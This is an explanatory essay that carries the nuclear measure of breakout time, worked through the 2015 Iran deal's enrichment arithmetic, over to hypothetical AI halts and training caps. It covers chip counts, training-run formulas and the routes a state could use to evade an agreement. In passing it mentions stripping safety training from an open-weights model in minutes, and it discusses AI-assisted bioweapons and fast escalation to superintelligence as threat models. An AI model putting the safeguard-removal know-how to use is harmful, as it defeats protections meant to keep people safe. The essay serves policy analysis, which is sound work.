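# Breakout time as a measure for comparing AI halts and training caps

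## What is breakout time, and which AI agreements is it used to compare?

Breakout time is how long a state would need, once it decides to break an agreement, to reach the capability that the agreement forbids. The concept comes from nuclear arms control, where it shaped the negotiations that led to the 2015 agreement on Iran's nuclear programme. Since 2025, some writers have applied it to agreements, so far hypothetical, that would restrict AI development.

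Breakout time means little by itself, so arms controllers compare it with the response time, which is how long the other parties need to detect a violation, confirm it, decide what to do and act. If a state could break out in a week, inspectors who visit once a month might only find out afterwards. If it needs a year, the other parties have time for a second inspection, diplomacy, sanctions or an attack on the facility.

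Nuclear analysts usually define breakout time as the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) uses "breakout" in this sense, which excludes the work of turning the uranium into a device. Others use the word more loosely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Are Iran's Nuclear and Missile Capabilities* describes Iran "breaking out" to develop a nuclear weapon. A related term, nuclear latency, covers a country's whole underlying capacity to build such weapons. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) treats latency as a spectrum, with a uranium mine and a small research reactor near the bottom and large-scale enrichment, explosives expertise and suitable missiles near the top, and it places Iran high up. Latency has no unit, but breakout time measures one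 part of it in weeks or months, which negotiators can bargain over.

### Enrichment and the basic calculation

Natural uranium consists almost entirely of two isotopes, which are forms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7% is uranium-235, which can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb, and nearly all the rest is the slightly heavier uranium-238. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Power reactors typically use uranium enriched to less than 5%, some research reactors use 20%, and weapons use about 90%. Iran enriches uranium with gas centrifuges, which spin uranium hexafluoride, a gaseous uranium compound, at high speed so that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so operators connect many of them into cascades. A cascade produces enriched uranium and a depleted waste stream called tails.

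Engineers count the effort in separative work units. The standard formula gives every concentration x a value, V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x)), which is zero for a half-and-half mixture and grows towards either pure isotope. The work is then:

work = P × V(product) + W × V(tails) − F × V(feed)

Here P, W and F are the kilograms of uranium in the product, tails and feed. A plant's capacity is the number of these units its centrifuges can deliver in a year.

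How much material a bomb takes is partly a matter of convention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, uses a "significant quantity", which its *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines as the approximate amount of material from which the agency cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. For highly enriched uranium (20% uranium-235 or more), this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. The figure allows for processing losses, and the agency warns against confusing it with a critical mass, the least amount that sustains a chain reaction.

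About 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains 25 kg of uranium-235. To make it from natural uranium, a plant that leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails needs about six tonnes of feed and about 5,400 units of work. Most of that work comes early, because the machines have to move about 140 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235 at the start, but only four at 20% enrichment. The plant has done nearly two thirds of the work when the uranium reaches 3.67%, nine tenths at 20%, and about 98% at 60%.

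A stock of enriched uranium is therefore work that the state has already done and put on a shelf. The basic calculation subtracts it:

breakout time = (work for one significant quantity − work stored in the stockpile) ÷ installed capacity per year

The result is a theoretical minimum, because operators also need time to rearrange the cascades for higher enrichment and to run gas through them until the output settles.

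The IAEA plans its inspections using related reasoning, but it starts from material that a state already has and might divert. It estimates the conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn that material into the metal parts of a bomb. This is 7 to 10 days for highly enriched uranium metal, one to three weeks for highly enriched uranium in oxide and other pure compounds, one to three months for material in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for uranium enriched below 20%. These worst-case estimates assume that the state already has every facility, has rehearsed the process with dummy materials, and has built and tested the non-nuclear parts. They leave out transport and final assembly.

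The IAEA uses such estimates to set how quickly it aims to detect a theft by the state itself. The 2001 edition of its glossary gives timeliness goals of one month for unirradiated material that can be used directly in a weapon, three months for irradiated material of that kind, and one year for material, such as low-enriched uranium, that would need further enrichment. These goals match the estimates only loosely. Highly enriched uranium metal could be made into bomb parts in ten days, but the goal for detecting its loss is one month. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, a paper by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, examines whether such goals are good enough. The agency accepts longer goals in states where it has concluded that nothing undeclared exists.

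### How the 2015 Iran deal used the result

Iran agreed to the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015) with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The Obama administration estimated that Iran's breakout time before the deal was two or three months and wanted it to be at least a year.

The starting figure is easy to reproduce. Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges under the deal, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2016). Counting those that stayed installed, it must have had over 19,000, of which only about half were enriching. It also had tonnes of low-enriched uranium. With that much feed, a plant can stop stripping the gas once it is back at the natural level, which wastes some uranium but cuts the work for one significant quantity to about 1,450 units. If 10,000 IR-1s, Iran's basic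 centrifuge, each do the commonly assumed 0.9 units a year, they need just under two months. Adding the time to set up the cascades would bring the total into the range officials gave.

The negotiators then worked on the terms of the calculation: the number of machines, the size of the stockpile and its level of enrichment. They also confined enrichment to one site, which makes the number of machines easier to check. The main limits in the text of the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* were these:

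| Subject | Limit | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Centrifuges for enrichment | 5,060 IR-1s in at most 30 cascades | 10 years |
| Enrichment level | 3.67% | 15 years |
| Enriched uranium in stock | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride at up to 3.67%, or the equivalent in other forms | 15 years |
| Sites | Natanz only; up to 1,044 IR-1s stay at Fordow, without uranium | 15 years |
| Research with advanced centrifuges | Four named models, with no build-up of enriched uranium | 10 years |
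| Extraction of plutonium from spent fuel | None | 15 years |

A stock of 300 kg of the gas at 3.67% contains 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of a significant quantity, and took about 940 units of work to enrich. That leaves about 4,400 units to do. At 0.9 units each, 5,060 machines do about 4,550 units a year, so the job takes between eleven and twelve months, almost exactly the target.

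A one-year breakout time required limits on both Iran's centrifuges and its enriched uranium stockpile. With 5,060 centrifuges and its old stockpile, Iran's breakout time would have been a little under four months. With 10,000 centrifuges and the smaller stockpile, it would have been about six months. The official US estimate for 5,060 centrifuges and the smaller stockpile was at least one year. The Congressional Research Service describes that estimate as holding for at least ten years and only for enrichment at declared facilities.

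Most of the surplus machinery stayed in Iran. The deal required Iran to remove its excess centrifuges, along with pipework and the inverters that control their motors, and store them in Hall B of the Natanz plant under continuous IAEA monitoring. Iran could use the stored IR-1s only to replace failed machines, one for one. Surplus centrifuges from Fordow, which had held about 2,700 according to the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, went to the same hall. One cascade at the pilot plant stayed in place, but Iran had to remove the rotors and inject epoxy resin into the pipes.

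The steps taken on the other items were harder to undo. Iran was building a reactor at Arak that could have produced plutonium for weapons. Under the deal, it had to remove the reactor vessel and fill its openings with concrete, though it kept the vessel. It also had to sell any enriched uranium above the 300 kg limit abroad in exchange for natural uranium, or dilute it to the natural level. By January 2016, when the deal took effect, Iran had eliminated 98% of its uranium stockpile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Iran could return stored centrifuges to service in months, but it would have to replace the lost uranium by enriching from the beginning.

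A year also left time for the deal's own procedures. If the IAEA suspected an undeclared site and Iran's explanations did not satisfy it, the two had 14 days from the request for access to reach an arrangement. A joint commission of the parties then had 7 days to settle the matter and Iran had 3 more to comply, 24 days in all. A complaint about serious non-compliance could take 15 days in the commission, 15 with ministers or an advisory board, another 5 in the commission and 30 at the UN Security Council before the old sanctions returned, a total of 65 days, or longer if the parties agreed to extensions. A two-month breakout would have ended before then, while a twelve-month breakout would have left the other parties most of a year to see whether the sanctions worked.

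The one-year breakout time was meant to be temporary. The Congressional Research Service notes that the limits on capacity and stockpile would start to expire in January 2026, and that the breakout time would then begin to fall. Critics also pointed to the end of the eighth year, when Iran could start making two advanced centrifuge models, the IR-6 and the IR-8, at up to 200 of each per year, at first without rotors. The Bipartisan Policy Center warned that this would give Iran a "surge capacity" as soon as the initial period ended.

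### What happened to the estimate after 2018

President Trump announced in May 2018 that the United States would end its participation in the Iran nuclear deal. From July 2019 the IAEA found that Iran was exceeding the deal's limits, and in February 2021 Iran stopped the additional monitoring the deal required. According to the Congressional Research Service, a State Department official said in March 2022 that Iran would need as little as one week to produce enough uranium for one weapon. In May 2025 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated the time as "probably less than one week".

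Iran's breakout time fell from a year to a week mainly because of its stockpile. Iran had begun to enrich uranium to 60%, and producing one significant quantity from that material takes only about 60 separative work units if the plant leaves its tails at 20%. Even the 5,060 old centrifuges the deal allowed could do that in about five days on paper. Once a state holds enough uranium at 60%, limiting its centrifuges adds almost no breakout time.

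Returning to the deal would not have restored a one-year breakout time either. State Department officials expected a breakout time longer than before but still under twelve months, because Iran had learned to run better centrifuges. Eric Brewer, formerly of the National Intelligence Council, said in 2021 that without this experience Iran would probably have used less efficient machines in a breakout. Engineers keep such knowledge even after a party gives back its uranium and stores its machines.

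In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. A second campaign began on 28 February 2026. In May, according to Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran's nuclear capability* (2026), US intelligence still held to its estimate from the previous summer that Iran would need up to a year to build a weapon. A JNS report is headlined *Iran still 9-12 months from acquiring nuclear weapon*. Both estimates are for a complete weapon, so comparing them with the earlier "one week" does not show that the breakout time has grown fiftyfold.

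There seems to be no current public estimate of Iran's breakout time for the uranium alone, and it is hard to see how anyone outside Iran could make a good one. In November 2026 the IAEA could not verify the location or state of 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, or the whereabouts of 8,599.6 kg of lower-enriched material, as The Business Times reported in *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. The agency also said it cannot conclude that Iran has diverted nothing, which The Times of Israel reported in *UN agency can't confirm Iran hasn't diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*. US and Iranian officials have said during 2026 that enrichment has not resumed, and Iran's foreign minister has said that the material lies under rubble. These statements may well be true, but the calculation needs a measured stockpile and a count of working centrifuges, and inspectors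 currently have neither.

### Objections in the Iran debate

Breakout time leaves out the time needed to build the weapon. A state with 25 kg of uranium-235 in gas form still has to convert the gas to metal, cast and machine the parts, and surround them with explosives that compress the metal evenly from all sides. When the negotiations ended, US intelligence thought these steps would take Iran about a year. It assumed Iran could do them alongside enrichment, so the total was also about a year, and leaving them out made little difference.

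By 2022, the time Iran needed to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb had shrunk to a week, but a State Department official still estimated that the weapon steps would take about a year. Quoting the week alone therefore made Iran look much closer to a bomb than it was. Officials also disagreed about the year. General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Congress in March 2023 that Iran would need "several months" to produce an actual weapon, but did not explain his assumptions.

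The usual reply is that uranium enrichment is the part outsiders can count and limit. It takes large plants, metered material and thousands of machines, while a team of weapon designers can work in an ordinary laboratory. The deal restricted weapon design separately, by banning computer simulations of nuclear explosions, certain detonation systems and work with uranium metal. A State Department official told the Congressional Research Service in 2021 that breakout was "a useful metric to help quantify" what the negotiators wanted. That is a good reason to use breakout time when choosing limits, but much of the public argument mistook it for a forecast of when a country will have a bomb.

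**Secret sites.** Breakout in the strict sense uses declared capacity, which other states know about and will soon see in use. In a sneak-out, the state uses capacity it never declared. The one-year figure for Iran covered only the declared plants, although the US government had assessed that Iran was more likely to make its weapons uranium in covert ones.

Supporters of the deal pointed to the monitoring. A secret plant would have to get uranium and centrifuges from somewhere, and the IAEA was to track all uranium ore concentrate for 25 years and the stock of centrifuge rotors for 20, with a 24-day procedure for suspicious sites. IAEA and US officials said before and after 2016 that they were confident of detecting an attempt at either kind of site, and neither has publicly described evidence of covert production. This is a reasonable answer, but it depends entirely on the inspections. Breakout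 time can't replace them, because it can't be calculated for a plant whose capacity is unknown.

An Iranian enrichment plant at Isfahan now falls between the two categories. Iran declared it to the IAEA in 2025 but has not yet let inspectors see it, as Reuters reports in *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Other states know the plant exists, so it is hardly secret, but they don't know how many machines it holds.

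Analysts using the same formula can reach quite different breakout times for the same deal, because the inputs involve judgement. Under the deal's limits, raising the assumed output of an IR-1 from 0.8 to 1.0 units a year cuts the breakout time from about thirteen months to ten and a half. Leaving 0.4% in the tails instead of 0.3%, which uses more natural uranium but less enrichment work, cuts it by a little over a month. If a skilled designer needed only 15 kg of uranium-235, it would fall to six months.

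The largest disagreement is about the machines stored in Hall B. The one-year breakout time assumes that they stay there. If Iran had instead brought back 1,000 stored IR-1s every month from the day it broke the deal, breakout would have taken about seven months. Bringing back some of the stored IR-2m machines, a more powerful model, would have shortened it further. Reasonable people disagreed about how quickly Iran's technicians could have done this, an engineering question that can't be answered from the deal's text.

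This objection can be only partly answered. Someone comparing two packages of limits can use the same assumptions for both, and the ranking will often be right even if the estimated months are wrong. The ranking will not be reliable if the packages differ in the very thing that is uncertain, for example if one stores the machines and the other destroys them. A promise of "at least a year" depends on the absolute number, so it is subject to all the uncertainty in the inputs.

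### Chips, training runs and the two kinds of AI agreement

In proposals for agreements about AI, specialised computer chips take the place of centrifuges. These chips perform many simple calculations in parallel, and AI companies link tens of thousands of them in data centres. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, and the size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the numerical precision common in training. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A run of that size would take 10,000 H100s about twelve days at full speed, and longer in practice because chips spend part of their time waiting for data.

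States and companies own many kinds of chip, so analysts express a mixed stock in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same total computing speed. This conversion leaves out some differences between chips. Nvidia's H200, for instance, has more and faster memory than the H100 but still counts as one H100 because it computes about as fast. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, the H200 was the most advanced Nvidia chip that China could buy under licence in November 2026. Declared chips are those whose number and location a state has reported to the body that checks an agreement, and the distinction between breakout and sneak-out applies to chips too.

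Training produces a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the model turns an input into an output. Developers usually train in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text or other data across an enormous collection. In post-training, developers adjust it with examples of good answers, human ratings, and tasks that the model practises and is scored on. The finished weights are a computer file that holds the result of all this computation, much as enriched uranium holds past separative work, but anyone who has the file can copy it for almost nothing. Running a finished model to answer questions is called inference, and it uses largely the same chips as training.

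This last fact separates the two kinds of agreement. A training cap forbids training runs above a set number of FLOP but does not limit how many chips a state owns. Its data centres can go on serving customers, running models and training smaller ones, so inspectors have to tell permitted computing from forbidden computing on the same machines. The Iranian equivalent would have been a deal that capped enrichment at 3.67% but left all 19,000 centrifuges and the old stockpile in place. Iran would still have been two or three months from a bomb's worth of uranium.

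A halt stops frontier AI development, meaning work on systems more capable than the best existing ones, and limits the chips that could be used to resume it. An agreement can remove chips from the state's control, disable them in place, or consolidate them at a few monitored sites. Each method has a rough precedent in the 2015 Iran deal, respectively the uranium sold abroad, the cascade filled with epoxy resin, and the centrifuges kept in Hall B. Writers who compare a cap with a halt by breakout time ask how long a state would take under each to reach a dangerous AI capability after deciding to cheat. No one has a figure for that danger point as definite as the nuclear threshold of 25 kg of uranium-235.

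As of November 2026, no agreement between states contains a training cap or a halt. The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI (Berkowitz 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In November their leaders reached an understanding on human control of military decisions, but it appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

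## What would be timed in an AI agreement?

In the Iran deal, everyone agreed to measure breakout time to the same endpoint, 25 kg of uranium-235. Writers on AI also use the term "breakout time", but they measure it to different events, so two estimates for the same AI agreement can differ by years without either being wrong.

### Where the clock starts and stops

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, use the term in two senses. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that favours a worldwide halt, and their paper is an agenda of about 400 open questions. Some of these concern "compute breakout time". Compute means AI chips and the calculations they perform, and the breakout time is how long an actor would need to carry out a particular prohibited activity, such as making AI chips in secret or building a covert data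 centre. The paper leaves open how long China or North Korea would need to produce an H100-class chip from different starting points, whether an older factory's chips would perform 1.3 times or five times worse, and how far production could grow if a government placed a trillion-dollar order.

In the questions about a long moratorium, breakout time is "the time it takes to succeed once efforts start in earnest", and success means having dangerous AI. Compute breakout ends earlier, when a state has finished a covert data centre but has not yet trained anything. Timing only this step is like timing the construction of a secret enrichment plant but not the enrichment. Inspectors can use compute breakout time to decide how often to look for new buildings, but it covers only the beginning of what the state has to do.

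In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the same institute. They are concerned with breakouts that end in superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. They concede that a country might reach superintelligence quickly if the world's existing chips survive. If the world decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain that produces them, they think a country might need a decade or more to rebuild the infrastructure, plus time for training.

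In a proposal for an AI pause that appeared online in September 2026, breakout time is how long a skilled, well-funded team would need to get from the best model the agreement permits to an AI that could take control from humans, or that individuals could use for mass-casualty attacks. A pause that sets its limit just below the dangerous level may look safe but leave a cheating state only a few weeks of work from such an AI. On this view, negotiators should first choose the breakout time they want (the proposal's minimum target is two to three years) and then set the limit low enough to produce it.

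In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Li Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, defines catch-up time as the number of months a leading country could pause and still remain ahead of a follower that keeps going. Subtracting the time the leader needs to restart its programme gives what Gan calls the response window.

Breakout time also depends on when the clock starts. If it starts when a state decides to break the agreement, it leaves out the time the state spent on legal preparation, such as hiring researchers, collecting text, writing training software and testing it on small runs. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted requires neither approval nor monitoring for runs below 10^22 FLOP. The IAEA's nuclear estimates account for this kind of preparation by assuming that the state has already rehearsed with dummy materials. An estimate for AI should also assume that the state has prepared,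 or it will overstate the breakout time.

### The stages of a breakout

A state that wants to train a forbidden model has to go through several stages, and extra chips speed up some of them much more than others.

| Stage | What the state does | Effect of more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the chips | Takes chips out of the inspectors' control or reconnects disabled ones, then powers and cools them | None, or a delay, since there are more chips to install |
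| Preparing data and methods | Collects and cleans data, writes and tests the training software | Slightly shorter, because experiments use chips |
| Pretraining | Runs the main training computation | Shorter almost in proportion, as long as the network keeps up |
| Post-training | Adjusts the model with examples, ratings and practice tasks | Partly shorter, since people still have to check results |
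| Putting the model to use | Runs copies of the model for the intended purpose | Depends on the purpose |

The first stage differs between a training cap and a halt. Under a cap, the data centres are already running, so an operator only has to stop serving customers and start the forbidden run. Under a halt, the state may have to recover its chips from storage or repair them. Scher and colleagues would also ban any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. A state that wanted 10,000 chips from permitted groups would need to collect 625 groups and connect their chips with fast cables and switches. It could skip some of this work if it could split a training run across distant sites, and Barnett and Scher list the state of such distributed training as a topic that needs research.

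The time needed to prepare methods depends on what the agreement says about research. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has published a scenario called Plan A. In Gan's summary, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040. Companies may keep inventing training algorithms if they publish them, and a consortium decides which ones are too dangerous to use. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* points out that a defector could apply all the banned techniques at once and gain a large advantage almost immediately. Preparation would then take very little time, because the pause itself would have produced a public list of methods to use.

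Scher and colleagues would restrict the research itself, and they think inspectors could check this because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. That would keep the list from growing, but those people would keep what they already know, as Iran's engineers kept their experience with better centrifuges.

A state could also skip pretraining, usually the stage that needs the most chips, by post-training an existing model. Barnett and Scher note that if someone could make an existing model dangerous by fine-tuning it, which means briefly continuing its training on selected examples, even a small amount of compute would be dangerous. Inspectors would then have to watch small clusters as well as large ones.

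The compute stage, which is the part of a breakout spent on the training run, can be calculated from four quantities:

compute stage in days = FLOP needed ÷ (chips × FLOP per second per chip × share achieved in practice × 86,400)

The last number is the seconds in a day. The share achieved accounts for time chips spend waiting and for chips that fail during a long run. Scher and colleagues assume 50% when they estimate what training runs cost. At that share, 10,000 H100s would finish a run of 10^25 FLOP in about 23 days. The speed per chip has to match the number format used in the run, since an H100 performs about twice as many operations a second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones.

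The total breakout time is the sum of the stages, less any overlap. Suppose a state needs 30 days to get its chips and 60 days to prepare data and methods, does both at once, and needs another 40 days for post-training. These three figures are invented and held fixed for simplicity. With the 23-day run, the breakout takes 123 days, compared with 153 without the overlap.

The length of the training run is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so the first cuts to a large stock add little time. Halving the stock from 10,000 chips to 5,000 lengthens the run by 23 days, while halving it from 1,000 to 500 adds 231 days. In the example, the run takes up less than a fifth of the breakout time at 10,000 chips and more than four fifths at 500. An agreement that limits chips therefore adds substantial time only after it has cut the stock so far that the training run is the longest stage. With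 a larger stock, most of the breakout time is spent getting people, data and cables.

### The fastest route

A state may have several ways to get the chips for a breakout. It can use chips the agreement let it keep, restore chips the agreement disabled, make new ones, or use chips it never declared. These routes differ in how long they take to start and how many chips they supply, so each gives a different total time. The state's breakout time is the shortest of these.

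A restriction lengthens breakout time only if it slows the quickest route. If a state needs ten years to build its own chip factories but nine months to restore the chips in a sealed warehouse, its breakout time is nine months, and stricter controls on factory equipment would not change that. The decade that Scher and colleagues mention applies only if every quicker route is closed.

A state can also combine routes to finish sooner than it could by any one of them. For example, suppose a training run needs 20,000 chip-months, meaning 20,000 chips working for a month or the equivalent. A state that keeps 1,000 chips would need 20 months. If it instead restored 3,000 disabled chips in six months and trained on those alone, it would need nearly 13. If it started at once on its 1,000 chips and added the others when they were ready, it would finish in nine and a half. This assumes that the run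 can absorb new chips partway through, which takes some engineering but is plausible. An analyst who calculates each route separately and reports the shortest time will therefore get a breakout time that is somewhat too long.

Undeclared chips are the hardest route to quantify. Scher and colleagues argue that these chips will still matter when newer and better ones make up most of the world's computing power, because the risk comes from the absolute number of chips outside monitoring. The formula supports this, since a hidden stock of 5,000 H100s would finish a given run in the same time whether it were half of the world's chips or a thousandth.

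In *Is a pause enforceable?*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) review eight proposals for checking an AI treaty and treat enforcement as dependent on detecting hidden capacity. They include a table showing where enforcement would break down for each measure, which could be used in breakout calculations. If the available methods would miss a cluster below a certain size, an analyst can assume that the state has one just under that size and calculate the breakout time from there.

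### Where uranium is a poor guide

Chips, like centrifuges, can be reused. The chips that trained a model can also run many copies of it, whereas centrifuges play no part in using a finished bomb. A bomb also uses up its uranium, so a state that wants a second one has to enrich another 25 kg.

Chips built during an agreement therefore stay available for a later breakout, as long as they still work. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause can leave the world worse off, partly because more computing power may be available when it ends, which may make progress faster and more dangerous. The writers on Plan A call this accumulated stock "dry tinder".

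AI models also help to build their successors. Researchers already use them to write code, plan experiments and improve training, so a state that starts with a better model will probably finish sooner. The September 2026 proposal emphasizes this effect. It predicts that the step from 80% to 100% of the way to dangerous capabilities will go faster than the step from 60% to 80%, unlike with uranium, where every pound takes the same work.

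The contrast is overdrawn, because enrichment also gets much quicker near the end. Only about 2% of the work is left once uranium reaches 60% enrichment. But engineers can calculate the remaining separative work exactly, and partly enriched uranium does not improve the centrifuges. Nobody has an equivalent formula for how much a model speeds up research.

Gan's model gives an idea of how strong the effect could be. It follows AI development from an "Automated Coder", which automates machine learning engineering, to an AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. For the same amount of compute, research at the end is ten times as fast as at the beginning. At full speed, the whole process takes 18 months, and the second half takes only about three. Part of the acceleration comes from chips, since compute in the model doubles every six months. All of these inputs are assumptions rather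 than measurements. If they are roughly right, a pause halfway through would leave about three months of full-speed work, compared with 18 months for a pause at the start.

A state may also start from a model that it did not train. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and no treaty can recall them all. Weights can also be stolen, and Barnett and Scher judge that AI developers' security falls far short of what would stop a determined state. The IAEA discovers diverted uranium partly by measuring a stock and finding less than the records show. A similar check would not reveal copied weights, because the original file stays in place. A state's breakout time can therefore shorten overnight, and the party that calculated it may not know.

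### What should count as dangerous?

The formula needs a figure for the FLOP that would take a model to the danger point, but Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities. They therefore propose a low limit, banning new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. Anyone can download either model, and neither has caused a catastrophe, so the danger point for models trained with the methods of 2025 must be some way above the proposed limit, though nobody knows how far.

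The compute stage lengthens in proportion to the guess at the FLOP needed. At half speed, 10,000 H100s would need 23 days for 10^25 FLOP, nearly eight months for 10^26 and more than six years for 10^27. This requirement falls as methods improve. Scher and colleagues estimate that it has historically fallen by a factor of three a year, and some single inventions have cut it by more. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

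An estimate of breakout time for AI should therefore be a wide range. Comparisons between agreements are more reliable. A state with a tenth of the chips needs ten times as long for the same training run, whatever the run's size, so an analyst can work out the ratio between the compute stages under two agreements without knowing the FLOP figure. Comparing total breakout times does require that figure. If the danger point is low, the training run is short under both agreements, and the totals are similar because they consist mostly of stages that don't depend on chips.

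Barnett and Scher ask whether an agreement should guard against extinction, billions of deaths, or millions. The answer determines which AI capability marks the end of breakout time.

**Automated AI research.** Many writers would stop the clock when AI systems can carry out AI research without people, because progress after that might be too quick for any response. Scher and colleagues want to halt before this happens. Forethought argues that in the Plan A scenario, where compute and unused methods pile up, a single secret project could go from automated research to superintelligence within a week. If that is even roughly right, it makes little practical difference which of the two stops the clock. This danger point is hard to identify because automation arrives by degrees. It is unclear whether a model that does half of a laboratory's work has reached it, and the other parties would have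 to judge from tests that a cheating state has strong reasons to avoid or distort. The state would also need chips both to train the system and to run enough copies of it for the research to go fast.

Breakout time would be much shorter for AI help with biological weapons. The concern is an AI that enables someone without laboratory experience to make a dangerous virus. Running one copy of a model takes few chips, and a state might not need a large training run either. Barnett and Scher ask whether post-training alone could make a model assist with harmful requests, and they cite work by Dmitrii Volkov on removing the safety training from Llama 3, an open-weights model from Meta, in minutes. Removing safety training adds no knowledge, so this matters only if the model has already learned what a weapon-maker needs. If it has, the compute stage takes almost no time, and limits on chips would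 do almost nothing to lengthen it.

Breakout time was designed for states, so it also doesn't fit biological weapons well. A government with its own laboratories can already employ virologists, and individuals and small groups would gain most from a model that could help make these weapons. The danger starts when they get the weights, so security for the weights and rules on open release probably matter more here than how many months a government would need to build the model.

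Gan's danger point is the rival's frozen frontier, meaning the best model the other country had when both stopped. This has the advantage that the model already exists and its owner knows what went into it. But Gan's own example shows that a follower who reaches this point may not stay ahead. The follower starts six months behind and needs a year to catch up with a leader that has stopped. If the follower cheats from the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits it out, the leader is still the first to reach AI that surpasses all human scientists, in month 39.6. Once the follower is ahead, it has nobody left to learn from, and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. Catching up is therefore dangerous only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it militarily before either side goes further. Gan openly assumes that it is.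 The measure also cannot time a breakout by the leader, who has no rival ahead to catch, so Gan assumes a window of 12 months for that case.

### Trading a better model for fewer chips

If breakout time depends on both the starting model and the number of chips, negotiators can loosen the limit on one and tighten the limit on the other. The September 2026 proposal illustrates this with two pauses. One permits models no more capable than OpenAI's GPT-6 and lets a party hold N chips. The other permits models no more capable than Fable 5.0, an earlier model from Anthropic, but allows 2N chips. The proposal suggests that the two might have about the same breakout time.

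In the formula, the compute stages take equally long if a state needs twice as many FLOP to reach the danger point from Fable 5.0 as from GPT-6. A state with the weaker model also gets less help with its research, which lengthens the preparation, but with twice the chips it can run twice as many copies of its assistant. The factor of two is illustrative. No one has measured the real rate of exchange, and it would not be constant. Where the other stages take most of the time, a state gains little from doubling its chips, so negotiators could allow many more chips in return for a slightly weaker model.

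Analysts can subtract all the work stored in a uranium stockpile, but they can fully subtract the computation stored in a model only if the state goes on training that same model. If the state needs a larger model to reach the danger point, it usually has to start pretraining from the beginning, and the old model helps only indirectly, by generating training data or assisting the researchers.

The proposal would also let the supervising authority adjust the terms during the pause. If someone leaked a method that made training 20% more efficient, the authority might order the deletion of the best permitted model and make the next-best model the new limit. If someone released a powerful open model above the limit, the authority would reduce the number of chips each party could hold.

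Of these two adjustments, removing chips is easier to check, because inspectors can count chips in a hall but cannot confirm that a government has deleted its last copy of a model. Deletion also cannot set a state back further than the best open-weights model, which the proposal estimates is only six to eight months behind the leading closed ones. That gap is measured at the pace of an unrestricted race, with the whole industry's chips in use. A state with a small fraction of those chips would need much longer to close it, so deleting the best models would gain the most time under an agreement that also removes chips.

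## How fast could a state break out under a training cap that leaves its chips in place?

A state with a million AI chips could repeat the largest publicly known training run in about 17 days. Lowering the cap would not lengthen this time, because a state that breaks out ignores the cap and its chips are already running.

### The worked example

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used for AI, put the largest known training run at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP as of July 2026. The run produced Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025. Developers rarely publish such figures, and unofficial guesses for the largest models of 2026 go up to about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP.

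Suppose each H100-equivalent can perform 10^15 FLOP per second and the run achieves 35% of this. The earlier examples used 50%, but very large groups of chips tend to lose more time to waiting and breakdowns. One chip then does about 3 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so the run takes about 16.5 million chip-days. The table gives the length of the compute stage for this target and for targets ten times smaller and larger.

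| H100-equivalents | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 40 hours | 17 days | 165 days |
| 100,000 | 17 days | 165 days | 4.5 years |
| 10,000 | 165 days | 4.5 years | 45 years |

An inspector who wants a worst case should assume a higher share. At 50%, the million chips need 12 days and the 100,000 chips need 116. Training partly in 8-bit numbers could cut these times by up to half.

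Which column applies depends on the danger point. Anyone can pay to use Grok 4, and it has not caused a catastrophe, so with the methods of mid-2025 a dangerous model probably takes more than 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Better methods lower that figure. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 was not markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Opus 4 took 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, less than a third as much, though it calls this estimate speculative.

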